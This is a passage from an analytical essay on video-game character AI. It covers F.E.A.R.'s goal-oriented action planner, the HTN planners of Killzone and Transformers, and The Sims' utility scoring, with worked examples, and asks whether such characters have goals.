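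Orkin calls his version Goal-Oriented Action Planning (GOAP). Each character has a set of goals and a set of actions. A soldier with no goals does nothing, even when the player is in plain view. If a character has goals, the program takes the one with the highest priority and searches for actions that would achieve it.

The planner describes the world in a fixed-size array. Each slot holds one value, such as whether the target is dead, whether the weapon is loaded or which marked position the character occupies. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) lists 17 slots and 36 actions. A goal gives the desired value of one or more slots. Each action has a cost, as well as preconditions and effects that refer to these slots. An effect overwrites the old value, so the planner needs no separate lists of additions and deletions.

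Some conditions are outside the planner's control, such as whether there is enough room to dive into cover. An action can check these with its own code, and the planner rejects the action if the check fails.

The finished plan controls a state machine with three states, the same number as a *Pac-Man* ghost. One state moves the character to a destination, and the other two play animations. The planner determines when to switch between states, where the character should go and which animation to play.

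### A search worked by hand

Suppose a soldier's gun is empty and the player is across the room. The goal is "target dead", and the soldier has four actions, with costs made up for this example.

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gun loaded | Target dead | 2 |
| Reload | None | Gun loaded | 1 |
| Melee | Next to target | Target dead | 1 |
| Approach | None | Next to target | 3 |

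GOAP works backwards from the goal with A* ("A star"), a search method that game programmers mostly use for finding routes across a map. For each unfinished plan, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come, and it always extends the plan with the lowest total. Orkin's estimate is the number of slots that still have the wrong value. The search considers these plans:

| Plan so far | Cost so far | Still missing | Total |
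|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 | Next to target | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Attack | 2 | Gun loaded | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Approach, Melee | 4 | Nothing | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Reload, Attack | 3 | Nothing | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The planner starts with the two actions that would kill the target, Melee and Attack. It extends Melee first, because its total of 2 is lower than Attack's 3, but walking across the room brings that total to 4. Attack now has the lowest total, and adding Reload gives a complete plan with a total of 3. Each missing condition needs at least one more action, and every action adds at least 1 to the total, so the estimate is never too high and no other plan can have a lower total. The planner can therefore stop searching, and the soldier reloads and shoots.

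Small changes to the data produce different behaviour:

- If Approach costs 1 instead of 3, the melee plan costs 2, so the soldier charges.
- If Reload requires the soldier to be in cover, and taking cover costs 2, the gun plan costs 5. The melee plan still costs 4, so the soldier charges, although nobody has changed anything about melee.
- If the gun is already loaded, Attack is enough by itself and costs 2.
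- If the goal is "next to target" instead of "target dead", the plan is Approach alone. The soldier walks up to the player and stops.

The last change is the clearest sign of a stored goal, because it alters only one piece of data and the planner can use the same four actions to reach the new goal.

In *F.E.A.R.*, most actions have a cost of 1. If the general attack also had a cost of 1, the planner would select it from wherever the soldier stood, because going to cover and attacking from there takes two actions. Orkin raised the general attack's cost to 5, so the planner selects the two-action plan, which has a total cost of 2. A player who sees the soldier head for cover may conclude that it wants to stay alive. Soldiers do have separate goals for dodging and taking cover, but the preference here comes from the attack's higher cost, and the plan contains no prediction that cover makes the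 soldier safer.

The costs may matter less in play than in such examples. Jacopin (2014), in *Game AI Planning Analytics*, modified the game to log every plan and found no clear relation between an action's cost and how often characters used it. This may be because costs matter only when the planner has more than one way to reach the goal, and most of the logged plans were short.

### The soldier, the assassin and the rat

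Orkin illustrates the separation of goals and actions by putting three characters in the same level with the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier walks through a warehouse until it sees the player, then opens fire. The assassin moves through the warehouse invisibly, jumps up and clings to a wall, and leaps down to attack with its fists. The rat patrols along the ground like the soldier but never attacks, because it has no action that could hurt anyone. Its planner finds no plan for the higher-priority goal of killing, so the rat patrols instead.

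The two numbers in a ghost's memory counted as a target because the steering code used them. By the same reasoning, the rat should count as having the goal of killing the player, because its program stores the same condition as the soldier's and its planner uses that condition in a search. If a designer added a bite to the rat's actions, the rat would attack without any change to its goals. A realist could compare the rat to a prisoner who wants to escape but can't think of a way out.

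But the prisoner would leave if someone forgot to lock the door. Nothing that happens in the level will make the rat attack, because no event there gives it a new action. A rat whose only goal was patrolling would behave the same way in every situation. So for Dennett, saying the rat wants to kill the player should be like saying the lectern wants to stay where it is, because neither helps us predict anything. A ghost's target outside the maze does help us predict its behavior, even though the ghost can't reach it, because the target determines which corner the ghost circles.

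Both sides can be right if having a goal is different from acting for it. The rat has a stored goal of killing the player, but none of its behaviour is directed at that goal, because none of its actions has a recorded effect that leads towards it.

In the game Monolith released, a planner controls the rats. In almost four hours of logged play, Jacopin found that one rat received 393 plans, many of them long after the player had left its tunnel. The rats kept getting the same plan, and Jacopin asks whether a planner is the best way to run them. A fixed script would have produced the same behaviour, so an observer could hardly have guessed that a planner was searching for the rats' actions.

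Jacopin also suggests that a game could keep recurring plans in a table and look them up by starting situation and goal. One sequence, going to a marked position and using the object there, made up 2,355 of the 6,679 plans logged. A character with such a table would no longer search for these plans or predict what its actions would do. It would still have a stored goal, because a different goal would lead to a different entry. The list that could replace the second corridor guard's search has entries only for situations, so a guard using it would have no stored goal and would not search or predict.

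### The blocked door

Orkin returns several times to the example of a player who holds a door shut, most fully in a paper on agent architecture. A soldier sees the player in an office, and its most relevant goal is to kill the enemy. The planner produces two actions, going to the target and attacking it at close range. The player then slams the door and stands against it, so the soldier no longer has a route.

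At this point another goal, getting past an obstacle, becomes the most relevant. The plan for it is a single action, kicking the door. The door stays shut, and the program records in the soldier's memory that it is blocked, so the obstacle goal stops being relevant and the soldier returns to the goal of killing. The planner returns the same two actions, but the route-finding code now avoids the door and finds a route through a window. The window is an obstacle too, so the soldier switches to the obstacle goal again, dives through and attacks.

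The player sees a single pursuit, but in the program control passes back and forth between two goals. The plan for killing the player is the same before and after the kick, and only the route changes. This still counts as replanning because the failure triggers a search for another way to reach the original goal, which stays in the soldier's goal set throughout. A *Halo 2* character, by contrast, moves to the next behaviour in its list.

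The soldier remembers the failure only for that door and doesn't learn what its actions do. Kicking is still listed as a way through blocked doors, so the soldier would kick the next one too. Orkin suggested in 2004 that characters could discover new effects of their actions by observation or experiment, but Monolith had not tried this in any game. *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers therefore have all seven features except learning.

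STRIPS had a separate program, PLANEX, to deal with failures. PLANEX supervised the robot while it carried out a plan (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). It had to cope with blocked doors and blocks that had moved, because making a new plan after every step would have taken too much computing time (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008, *EP 6.2*). *F.E.A.R.* can make a new plan when the old one fails because its description of the world is so small.

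In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin's essay, Richard Evans, whose work on social behaviour in games inspired *F.E.A.R.*'s squads, argues that replanning doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the planner passes on its decision without the reasons for it. If a character has to reach its vehicle and avoid some monsters, but the route-finding code receives only the destination, the code will choose a short path full of monsters, and after replanning it may choose another one just as bad. Evans thinks that storing a list of failed routes only hides the problem. Orkin replies that in *F.E.A.R.* the planner and the code that carries out its plans share one memory, which includes the reasons for some failures. This is why the soldier finds the window. But the shared memory helps only with reasons that someone has programmed it to record, so Evans's objection still applies to the planner's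 other reasons.

### One target and one weapon

A soldier may carry several weapons and face several enemies, but the array has only one slot for a weapon and one for a target, so the planner can consider only one of each at a time. Other parts of the program choose them beforehand. In the worked example, a soldier with a loaded pistol in its holster might still reload its empty rifle, because the planner cannot compare the two guns. It also cannot check whether a different enemy would be easier to kill.

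The stored goal also doesn't specify who should die. Orkin notes that the planner only needs to find actions that would kill the soldier's target, whoever that is. If the targeting code switches from the player to someone else, the soldier will shoot at that person, though its stored goal hasn't changed. Anyone who holds that the soldier has an inner state representing the player's death must therefore count the targeting code as part of that state.

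Monolith's engineers wrote the effects of each action, and the planner does not check whether they are accurate. While testing the game, Orkin's team noticed soldiers turning their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance, which nobody had intended. The soldiers' active goal was "escape danger", but they were too far away for fleeing or flinching to be valid. The planner moved on to the next best action, looking at a disturbance, which the engineers had meant for noises. Looking at a grenade does not remove it, but the action's recorded effect was that the disturbance no longer existed, and that set the slot specified in the goal to the required value.

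Judged by its structure, then, the goal was to make "disturbance exists" false, whatever the programmers had called it. The "death" goal of *F.E.A.R.*'s characters has an even more misleading label. It has a priority of 100, against 8 for "work", but the characters aren't trying to get killed. The goal takes over only once a character has to die, and the planner then uses it to find a suitable way to do so, such as slumping over a desk.

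### Behaviour that a script could have produced

The characters sometimes surprised their own developers. Orkin describes a test in which a player could steal an enemy's weapon. The enemy ran to a wall, pulled off a pipe and came back to beat the player with it. The planner had to find a way to arm the character. The character couldn't draw a weapon because its holster was empty, but picking one up would also work, and the pipe was available. The plan had four steps: go to the pipe, pick it up, go to the target and attack.

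Orkin grants that a state machine or a set of rules could have produced the same behavior, but stresses that nobody had to write a rule for stolen weapons. The developer who was surprised by the pipe had good evidence of planning, because the team knew which rules the program contained. A player doesn't know the rules, so an enemy that fetches a pipe might, as far as the player can tell, be following a script for exactly that situation.

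A single clever episode is therefore weak evidence of a planner, but many different ones are better evidence, because somebody would have to foresee each of them to script it. Studios that use planners also have to deal with behaviour nobody foresaw. GDC Vault's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, a summary of a talk on the method's first ten years, says the behaviours it produced in the *Tomb Raider* games were often novel or unexpected, and that the studio Crystal Dynamics had its own ways of debugging them.

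### Flanking that nobody planned

Before the game came out, Monolith's staff said in GameSpot's *F.E.A.R. Designer Diary #2* that enemies would flank players and that a soldier pinned down behind cover might call for backup. A year later, Orkin explained what caused both behaviours.

The game groups nearby soldiers into squads, and a separate piece of code gives them orders using four routines. Soldiers can get to cover while one of them keeps firing, advance to cover nearer the player, move in single file, or search in pairs. An order becomes one more goal for each soldier, and the soldier may ignore it to run from a grenade. None of the routines involves flanking, but if a wall stands between a soldier and the only safe cover it has found, the soldier takes a back route and comes out at the player's side. Two soldiers who each move to nearer cover can also seem to be carrying out a pincer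 attack if the cover happens to be on either side of the player.

A player who thinks such a soldier is trying to outflank them is right that it has a goal but wrong about which one. Watching more fights may not correct the mistake. According to VICE, the building is full of oddly placed rooms whose only purpose is to provide positions for flanking attacks. When the only good cover is round the side, a soldier looking for cover and a soldier trying to flank take the same path, just as the lit door is also the open door while the lamp works. If there were also safe cover in front of the player, closer than the cover at the side, the two soldiers would be more likely to take different paths.

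The last survivor of a squad says something like "I need reinforcements", but Monolith never built a mechanism for bringing any. The player meets more enemies later in the level and assumes that they came in response, though they would have been there anyway. A human soldier's call for help is good evidence that the soldier is trying to get help, but in *F.E.A.R.* the dialogue code is separate from the planner, and the line shows only that the rest of the squad is dead.

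The squad code decides what the soldiers will do, and the program then picks lines of dialogue to match. Some of these lines have misled players into thinking that the spoken orders cause the actions. One player wrote on a forum that the enemies not only gave each other orders but actually followed them. Other lines make up for a lack of action. A soldier that stays put under fire can look stupid, so the game has it shout that it has nowhere to go.

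Petryszyn (2026), in *Gracze od 21 lat zachwycają się inteligencją przeciwników w F.E.A.R*, calls the enemies' intelligence an illusion, after the Monolith co-founder Jace Hall went back to the source code from 2003. This is a fair description of the flanking and the reinforcements. But it would be a mistake to conclude from these that the soldiers have no goals, because the planner does search for ways to kill its target.

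## Killzone 3 and Transformers: planners that expand written recipes

GOAP can combine a soldier's actions in any order that reaches the goal, including orders that no designer thought of. Several later games gave designers more control by using hierarchical task network (HTN) planners. An HTN planner starts from a task, such as attacking an enemy, and breaks it into smaller tasks using recipes that designers have written. artint.info's *Social Impact* names *Killzone 2* (2009), a shooting game by Guerrilla, as the first commercial game built this way. *Killzone 3* (2011) and High Moon Studios' *Transformers: Fall of Cybertron* (2012) also used HTN planners.

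### From a task to a list of actions

In *Exploring HTN Planners through Example*, Troy Humphreys, who worked at High Moon, describes two kinds of task. A primitive task is a single step a character can perform. A character called the Trunk Thumper, for instance, can uproot a tree or slam a trunk down on someone. A compound task is made up of other tasks. The planner expands compound tasks until only primitive ones are left, and the character then carries these out in sequence.

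Nau (2013), in *Game Applications of HTN Planning with State Variables*, works through a small case. A traveller is at home with €20, and the task is to travel to a park 8 km away. The planner has two recipes, or methods, for travelling:

- *On foot.* Condition: the distance is at most 4 km. Steps: walk there.
- *By taxi.* Condition: the traveller can afford the fare, which is €1.50 plus half a euro per kilometre. Steps: call a taxi, ride it there, pay the driver.

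Each step also has its own preconditions and effects, as in GOAP. The planner tries the first method, finds that 8 km is too far, and goes back to try the second. The fare is 1.50 + ½ × 8 = €5.50, so the taxi method passes. The planner then runs through its steps on a simulated copy of the world:

| After this step | Traveller | Taxi | Owed | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call taxi | Home | Home | €0 | €20 |
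| Ride taxi | Park | Park | €5.50 | €20 |
| Pay driver | Park | Park | €0 | €14.50 |

The simulation is necessary because riding a taxi requires a taxi at the house, and none is there at the start. The planner can accept the ride only because it has already recorded the predicted effect of calling the taxi.

### A task to perform, not a state to reach

The planner finishes when it has expanded every compound task into steps the traveller can carry out. It never compares the last row of the table with a desired result. Linköping University's *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2019) says there are "no goals to check", because the goals are implicit in the methods. If a designer added a taxi ride home to the end of the recipe, the planner would return the longer sequence as a correct plan for travelling to the park, provided the traveller could pay for both rides.

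Suppose GOAP had the same four actions, each with a cost of 1, and the goal "traveller at park". It would send the traveller on an 8 km walk, because the walking action has no distance limit of its own and the plan needs only one action. Without that action, GOAP would plan to call a taxi and ride it to the park, but not to pay, because the goal does not require the fare to be paid. If the traveller had only €5, the HTN planner would find no plan, even though its record of effects implies that walking would get the traveller there.

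Nau's methods contain the 4 km limit and the step of paying, but not the reasons for them. Presumably few people want to walk 8 km, and drivers expect to be paid. The methods also leave out the purpose of the whole recipe. A designer wrote the three steps because together they get someone to a distant place, but the planner uses only the steps and their conditions. *Halo 2*'s order of priorities also stored its developers' decisions without their reasons, though its tree had no record of what a behaviour would change.

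Designers may prefer this arrangement. Gamasutra's *Behind the AI of Horizon Zero Dawn*, on a later Guerrilla game, notes that they can assemble sequences of good behaviour that they expect to see in play. But they can't simply specify a new result. According to the documentation for one HTN tool, Ecosyste.ms' *bevy_htn*, programmers can't really set a goal state as they could with GOAP, and should design their tasks to produce the state they want.

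One part of a task can work like a stored goal. If somebody replaces "park" with "station", the same methods will take the traveller to the station, much as a ghost turns toward a new tile. But this works only for results a designer has provided for. The planner's records imply that calling a taxi to the park would put a taxi there. GOAP could accept "taxi at park" as a goal and find the one-action plan, but the HTN planner would need a new task with its own method.

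Designers can also make a task behave more like a goal. In the University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, the task of putting a container in a pile applies only if the container isn't already there. The designer has to write that check into the task, while GOAP makes it automatically for every goal. Some HTN planners also accept goal tasks, which artint.info describes as generalisations of STRIPS goals. A character with a goal task could have a stored goal in the full sense.

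Nau's planner therefore has an outcome model and looks several actions ahead, but it uses its predictions to check whether a recipe can be carried out, not to choose between outcomes. The order of the recipes determines which one it tries first. A planner that uses recipes can still choose by results, however. Nau also describes Bridge Baron, the 1997 world champion among bridge programs, which used HTN methods to generate the standard ways of playing a hand. A full tree of possible plays would have had about 10²⁴ endings on average, far too many to search in the minute and a half or so that the program had. These recipes cut the tree down until the program could search it, calculate the expected value of each option and choose on that basis.

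### A planner that predicts very little

Guerrilla's planner also left out most of the prediction. Verweij writes in *Hierarchically Layered MP Bot System* that every plan for an individual character in *Killzone 2* begins as the single task "behave", which means doing something useful in the current situation. The planner expands this task using the designers' rules, called methods. Each method has branches in a fixed order, and the planner takes the first one whose conditions hold. In Verweij's example, a character can eat with a fork or a spoon, and one that has both will use the fork because that branch comes first.

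The planner has no general record of what an action adds to or removes from the world, because the exact outcome of an action in the game is unpredictable. A method can only make the program store or delete a particular fact. Guerrilla made up for this by replanning five times a second. If a better hiding place turns up while a character is running for cover, the program keeps the task and changes the destination. Nau thinks the approach suited the game because Guerrilla needed to quickly produce actions that looked believable and consistent, rather than the best possible play.

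"Behave" names no result, so a programmer cannot redirect the character by changing it. The program doesn't predict effects, which makes it closer to *Halo 2*'s tree than to GOAP. Both the program and the tree go down an ordered list and test conditions against the current state of the world. The main difference is that Guerrilla's planner works out a whole sequence before the character moves, and tries another branch if it can't expand a task lower down. It searches through recipes rather than predicted states of the world. Guerrilla has kept the general method. *HTN Planning in Decima* (Verweij, 2024) presents HTN planning as what drives characters' high-level decisions in the studio's current engine.

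### What three planners did during play

Jacopin compared logs from *F.E.A.R.*, *Killzone 3* and *Transformers: Fall of Cybertron* to find out which plans the games actually use, since a planner's design shows only which plans are possible. His modified copy of *F.E.A.R.* logged each plan's time, character name and list of actions. While playing, he soon learned not to rush into a room and kill everyone, because that gave the planner no chance to produce meaningful plans. Developers of the other two games supplied data by playing them. Arjen Beij of Guerrilla played two sections of one *Killzone 3* level, and Humphreys played four levels of *Transformers*.

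| | F.E.A.R. | Killzone 3 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | GOAP | HTN | HTN |
| Play logged | About 3 h 45 min | 13 min | 35½ min |
| Plans | 6,679 | 2,349 | 8,751 |
| Plans per minute | 30 | 180 | 247 |
| Average actions per plan | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Different actions logged | 55 | 44 | 137 |
| Most plans for one character | 393 (a rat) | 463 (the player's partner) | 1,985 (Laserbeak) |

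The longer HTN plans are poor evidence of greater foresight, because a single recipe can add several actions at once, while GOAP has to find each one separately. The higher rates partly reflect how often the game calls the planner, so they don't show deeper planning either. The *Killzone 3* sample is also small, at thirteen minutes of one developer's play.

Much of the planning was routine. In *F.E.A.R.*, 2,355 plans, or 35% of the total, sent a character to use an object at a marked position. Jacopin gives the same number for the uses of a bookkeeping action in *Killzone 3*, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The *F.E.A.R.* figure is at least possible, since characters used such objects 2,566 times in all. In *Transformers*, 1,838 plans consisted of choosing a new point to attack from and flying there, and another 626 consisted of "asleep" followed by "idle". Although all three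 are shooting games, fewer than half of the logged actions in each were for attack or defence, and the rest were for things like patrolling and animation.

*Planification dans les jeux-vidéos* (2019), a later study of *F.E.A.R.* by Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, agreed with Jacopin that action costs have little effect in practice. According to *Topological planning with postunique and unary actions*, several actions may be defined with the same effect, but the game's checks on the situation can rule some of them out. If only one is left, its cost can't change the choice.

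Jacopin didn't record the goals or the starting situations, so when a character received the same plan ten times, we can't tell from the log whether all ten plans were for one goal or for several. Even a complete list of a character's plans may not be enough to identify its goals.

### Planning without search

If most plans are short and repetitive, a game may not need an open-ended search to find them. Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, in *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time* (2022), examined the *F.E.A.R.* code and Jacopin's data and argued that such plans fit a restricted class of problems, called SAS-PUT1. The class has four restrictions:

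- Each action changes exactly one variable.
- No two actions set the same variable to the same value.
- The plan puts its actions in a single order.
- No action occurs twice in a plan.

The second restriction matters most because it allows only one action to give a variable the value the goal requires, so the program has no alternatives to choose between.

Prévost and colleagues illustrate the method with a horse breeder modelled on a character in *Red Dead Redemption 2*. The breeder's bucket is on the floor, the water is at its source and the trough is empty. The goal is to have water in the trough and the bucket back on the floor. The program calculates the plan in three phases:

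1. It compares the start with the goal and finds that the water has to move. Only "fill trough" puts water in the trough, and it requires water in the bucket. Only "fill bucket" provides that.
2. It checks what else these actions require. Both need the bucket in the breeder's hands, so it adds "take bucket". The goal needs the bucket on the floor again, so it adds "drop bucket", which has to come after both filling actions because it would make them impossible.
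3. It sorts the actions to respect these constraints: take bucket, fill bucket, fill trough, drop bucket.

The program never tries an alternative and then abandons it. Its running time grows at most linearly with the number of actions plus the number of constraints on their order, whereas the time for a general search can grow exponentially.

Prévost and colleagues report generating plans of one to ten actions for 3.4 million characters in under 1.5 milliseconds, in tests based on three commercial games. This speed is hard to accept as stated, because it allows about 0.4 nanoseconds per plan, or fewer than two clock cycles on one core of their 3.7 GHz processor. Even if all eight cores shared the work, each plan would get about a dozen cycles, which seems too few to build and sort a list of actions. The claim that no search is needed follows from the restrictions, so it doesn't depend on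 this figure.

It is less certain that real games satisfy the restrictions. The researchers tested simplified versions that they wrote themselves, not the games' own code. They left movement out of the plans because a character can usually reach a position in more than one way, and treated each destination as a detail of some other action. In their model, a breeder given the single goal of feeding and watering the horses must always fill the trough first, because nobody can pick up the bucket once the hay is in the feeder. A designer who wants the other order has to split the goal in two.

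The soldier with the empty gun doesn't fit the class either. Shooting and melee both make "target dead" true, which breaks the second restriction. Prévost and colleagues would put a single generic attack in the plan and choose the kind of attack when the soldier carries it out. The planner then no longer has to search, but another part of the program has to decide between reloading and charging.

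### Whether the search matters

The horse breeder's program has a stored goal and an outcome model, and it plans several actions ahead. It also selects by outcome in a simple way, since it picks "fill trough" because that action's recorded effect is the value the goal requires. In another test, a harvesting machine from *Horizon Zero Dawn* has the single goal of storing refined ore, and its plan adapts to its situation. If it starts in working order but knows of no ore, it plans to scan for a deposit, share the location, harvest the ore, refine it and store it. If it has already harvested some ore but is damaged and under attack, it plans to fight, repair itself, refine the ore and store it. A search would have produced the same plans, so it is hard to see why the machine should need one to have a goal.

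Replacing the calculation with a table of finished plans would make a bigger difference. Suppose a programmer swaps the two filling actions for one that uses a hose to carry water straight from the source to the trough. Once the calculating program has processed the new list of actions, it will plan to use the hose. With a table made beforehand, the breeder will still go for the bucket, because the table doesn't record the effects of actions, which are needed to work out a new plan.

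Search is useful when several actions could meet the same need, especially when the choice affects what has to happen later. Even then, a planner may seldom search. A soldier with both a planner and the table that Jacopin suggests for recurring plans would look up the routine plan for using an object, but could still search if the player stole its gun. Most of the *F.E.A.R.* plans in the logs had only one or two actions, yet the same planner produced the four-step plan to fetch a pipe. What the soldier can plan depends on its goals, its actions and their recorded effects, not on how often long plans appear during play. For the same reason, the rat could not plan an attack even if it called the planner another 393 times.

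## The Sims: choosing the action with the best score

A *F.E.A.R.* soldier's planner works on one goal at a time, the one with the highest priority. The characters in *The Sims* (2000), a Maxis game about the daily life of a household, weigh several needs against one another, much as a hungry, tired and lonely person does. The player can give orders to these characters, called Sims, but Sims without orders choose for themselves when to eat, sleep, wash or chat.

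Sims choose actions by comparing scores, using a utility system. Dill's *Dual-Utility Reasoning* contrasts this with state machines and behaviour trees, which typically select an option through a series of yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no check for hunger needs a cut-off, while a score can rise gradually as a Sim gets hungrier.

### Objects that advertise

*Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (2001), by AI researcher Kenneth Forbus and the game's lead designer, Will Wright, explains how the program works. Each Sim has a level for each of its needs, including hunger, energy, hygiene, bladder, fun and social contact, and these levels change over time. An early design document, Doornbos's *Chapter 4* (1997), describes 16 levels, which the program updates every 20 ticks of the simulation's clock.

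The objects in the house, not the Sims, store the ways to meet a Sim's needs. Each object has a set of behaviours, and each behaviour has a procedure that carries it out, a check for whether it is possible, and some advertisements. An advertisement is a number for how much the behaviour will satisfy a particular need. A toilet, for instance, can advertise up to 70 for bladder. When a Sim chooses the toilet, it runs the procedure stored in the toilet. Don Hopkins, who worked on the game, says the important thing about this design is that people can plug in new objects without reprogramming the Sims.

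The strength of an advertisement can depend on the Sim's personality. For example, the advertisement for feeding the fish in an aquarium has a fun value between 1 and 11, which rises linearly with the Sim's playfulness. Advertisements can also weaken with distance. The program considers every possible behaviour of every object and picks the one that maximises the Sim's current happiness.

Forbus and Wright give no formula for happiness, but there is one in a design note from more than two years before the game's release, Doornbos's *"Find Best Action" Primitive* (1997). Each need has a response curve, which converts the need's level into a contribution to happiness. Above a cut-off, a higher level contributes nothing more. The program calculates the Sim's happiness with its current levels, then again with the advertised amounts added, and subtracts the first result from the second. It reduces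 this score for distance:

score after fading = score / (*k* × distance + 1)

The behaviour supplies *k*, and when *k* is 0, distance makes no difference. Doornbos was describing a first version, so the released game may have used a different formula.

### The fridge or the television

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a Sim has only two needs, food and fun, with levels from 0 (desperate) to 100 (fully satisfied). A food level of *F* contributes 100 − (100 − *F*)²/100 to happiness, so each missing point matters more the hungrier the Sim is. Fun contributes its own level up to a cut-off of 80. The fridge advertises 40 for food and the television 30 for fun.

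The Sim is hungry (food 30) and slightly bored (fun 60). Eating would raise food from 30 to 70 and food's contribution from 51 to 91, a gain of 40. Television would raise fun from 60 to 90, but only the part up to 80 counts, so the gain is 20. The fridge is ten tiles away and the television is two, and *k* is 0.1 for both. After fading with distance, the fridge scores 40/2 = 20 and the television scores 20/1.2 ≈ 16.7, so the Sim goes to the fridge.

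Earlier in the day, when it was less hungry, the same Sim would have watched television:

| Food level | Fridge before fading | Fridge after fading | Television after fading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 16.7 | Television |
| 60 | 16 | 8 | 16.7 | Television |
| 50 | 24 | 12 | 16.7 | Television |
| 40 | 32 | 16 | 16.7 | Television |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 16.7 | Fridge |

The choice switches at a food level of about 38, but would switch at 55 without fading. This number follows from the curves, the advertisements and the positions of the furniture, so no designer has to write a rule telling the Sim to eat at 38. By contrast, somebody had to decide the order of *Halo 2*'s priority list.

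Players of *The Sims 4* (2014) asked why Sims carry dirty dishes past the kitchen to a bathroom sink. *Q&A with Alleged Lead AI Programmer for Sims 4*, an anonymous forum post, reproduces answers by a user called rezination, who is almost certainly David "Rez" Graham, the game's lead AI programmer. The user replied that the choice depends mostly on distance, which the program estimated in a straight line, ignoring walls. *Pac-Man*'s ghosts take long detours for the same reason.

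### Choosing at random from the best

Forbus and Wright say that a Sim always chooses the action with the best score. But Wright recalls in PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* that in early versions the Sims nearly always did better on their own than under a player's orders. Maxis therefore made each Sim choose at random from a few of its top priorities. Hopkins gives a slightly different reason for the randomness, saying that Sims would otherwise behave like perfectly optimised robots.

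*The Sims 4* also picks at random from the top-scoring actions, but is more likely to pick those with higher scores. If the chances were proportional to the scores, the hungry Sim in the example would choose the fridge 20/(20 + 16.7) ≈ 55% of the time. An observer who saw it choose the television once could not conclude that it preferred television to food. The observer would need to see many choices under the same conditions to work out which option had the higher score.

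### Multiplying scores and avoiding flicker

Designers of other games usually give an action *a* a score by multiplying several factors:

*U*(*a*) = *N*₁(*g*₁) × *N*₂(*g*₂) × … × *N*ₙ(*g*ₙ)

Each *g* is a fact about the game, such as the distance to an enemy, and each *N* is a response curve that converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a soldier is considering throwing a grenade. The enemies are close together (0.9) and at a good range (0.8), but the soldier has no grenades left (0). The product is 0, so the missing grenade rules out the throw however good the other conditions are. But actions with more factors tend to get lower scores. Two factors of 0.9 give 0.81, while six give 0.53. Adding the factors instead would favor actions with more factors. In Doornbos's version, *The Sims* adds up the contributions of the needs and then multiplies the total by a factor for distance.

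A character that always switches to the highest-scoring action can go back and forth between two actions and finish neither. In the fridge example without fading, a Sim that starts eating at a food level of 54 would stop after a couple of bites, then get hungry and start again. Programmers usually prevent this by adding a small bonus to the current action's score. With a bonus of 4, a Sim watching television goes to eat when its food level falls below 50, and a Sim that is eating stops when the level passes 60, so between those levels it continues what it is doing.

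*The Sims 4* keeps Sims from switching activities too soon by lowering the scores of the alternatives. In Graham's example, a conversation and a game each score 5, and the Sim chooses the conversation. After some talking, its social need is partly met, so the conversation scores only 3. The program multiplies that 3 by an "opportunity cost" of 2 and subtracts the result from the game's score. This gives 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, and the program ignores any alternative that doesn't score above zero, so the Sim keeps talking. Designers had previously forced Sims to keep talking for a fixed time, such as 15 to 30 minutes on the game's clock, but then Sims failed to look after their other needs.

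The program stores no intention to finish a conversation, though a Sim that stays to talk may look as if it has one. A high enough score for another activity would end the conversation at once.

### The Joy Booth

Forbus and Wright turned the game's shower into a "Joy Booth" to show readers how to make a new object. A Sim steps in, takes a dose and comes out with higher levels of social contact, fun and mood, and slightly lower hygiene. The booth advertises strongly for the three needs it raises.

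The booth soon became popular with the whole family and the neighbours. They gave up sleep to use it and spent less time with each other, which weakened their relationships. Forbus and Wright compare it to heroin. In early versions, Sims kept using the booth until they collapsed.

Each of these choices could have had the best score at the time. Suppose a dose always scores 20, while going to bed scores 10, then 14, then 18 as a Sim gets more tired. The Sim takes three doses for 60 points, then collapses and loses 50, which leaves it with 10. If it had slept first and then taken two doses, it would have gained 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 and avoided the collapse. A program that looked three actions ahead would compare 50 with 10 and send the Sim to bed, but one that looked only one action ahead would compare 20 with 10 and choose the dose.

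The response curve for energy can partly make up for the missing lookahead. A designer who knows that tired people eventually collapse can make the curve steep at low energy levels, so that the bed outscores most other objects before that happens. This foresight is the designer's, and it works only if no object in the house scores higher than the designer allowed for.

But looking further ahead would not necessarily have saved the Sims' friendships. Energy is one of the needs in the happiness calculation, so a program that looked further ahead could take lost sleep into account. A relationship is a separate record of how one Sim feels about another, and the booth satisfies the need for social contact without improving any relationship. Unless a friendship's decline later lowered one of the Sim's needs, even a program that looked a year ahead would not count that decline against the booth.

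The word "addictive" is therefore slightly misleading. Someone with an addiction may take a drug despite knowing that it is ruining their friendships, but a Sim's program does not predict such damage.

Wright expected players to think about the long term. In an interview from 2000, quoted in OPB's *'The Sims,' gaming's ultimate social sandbox, turns 25* (2025), he compared the game to everyday life, in which people ask how to spend their time to be happy in both the short and the long term. The Sims themselves don't plan. According to PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer*, an interview with Graham, a Sim cannot decide to go to bed early so that it has time to exercise before work. *The Sims 4* does search for ways to carry out an action, but it doesn't use this search to choose the action. For example, once a Sim with a plate of food has decided to sit down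 and eat, the program searches through possible changes of posture and position, and tends to favour a seat near someone the Sim likes.

Programmers tried to add planning to both *The Sims 3* and *The Sims 4*, but playtesters could not tell why their Sims were doing things and felt that they had less control. Graham tells PC Gamer that he saw a man ride an escalator up to the third floor and immediately ride it down again. The man had probably realised that he was on the wrong floor, but a player who saw a game character do this would think it was a bug. A Sim that went to bed before it was tired would also look like a bug. Players would probably have missed real planning in *The Sims*, even though players of *F.E.A.R.* saw flanking plans that did not exist.

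### Two things called utility

In most utility systems in games, "utility" means a score attached to an action, while economists usually use the word to mean the value of an outcome.

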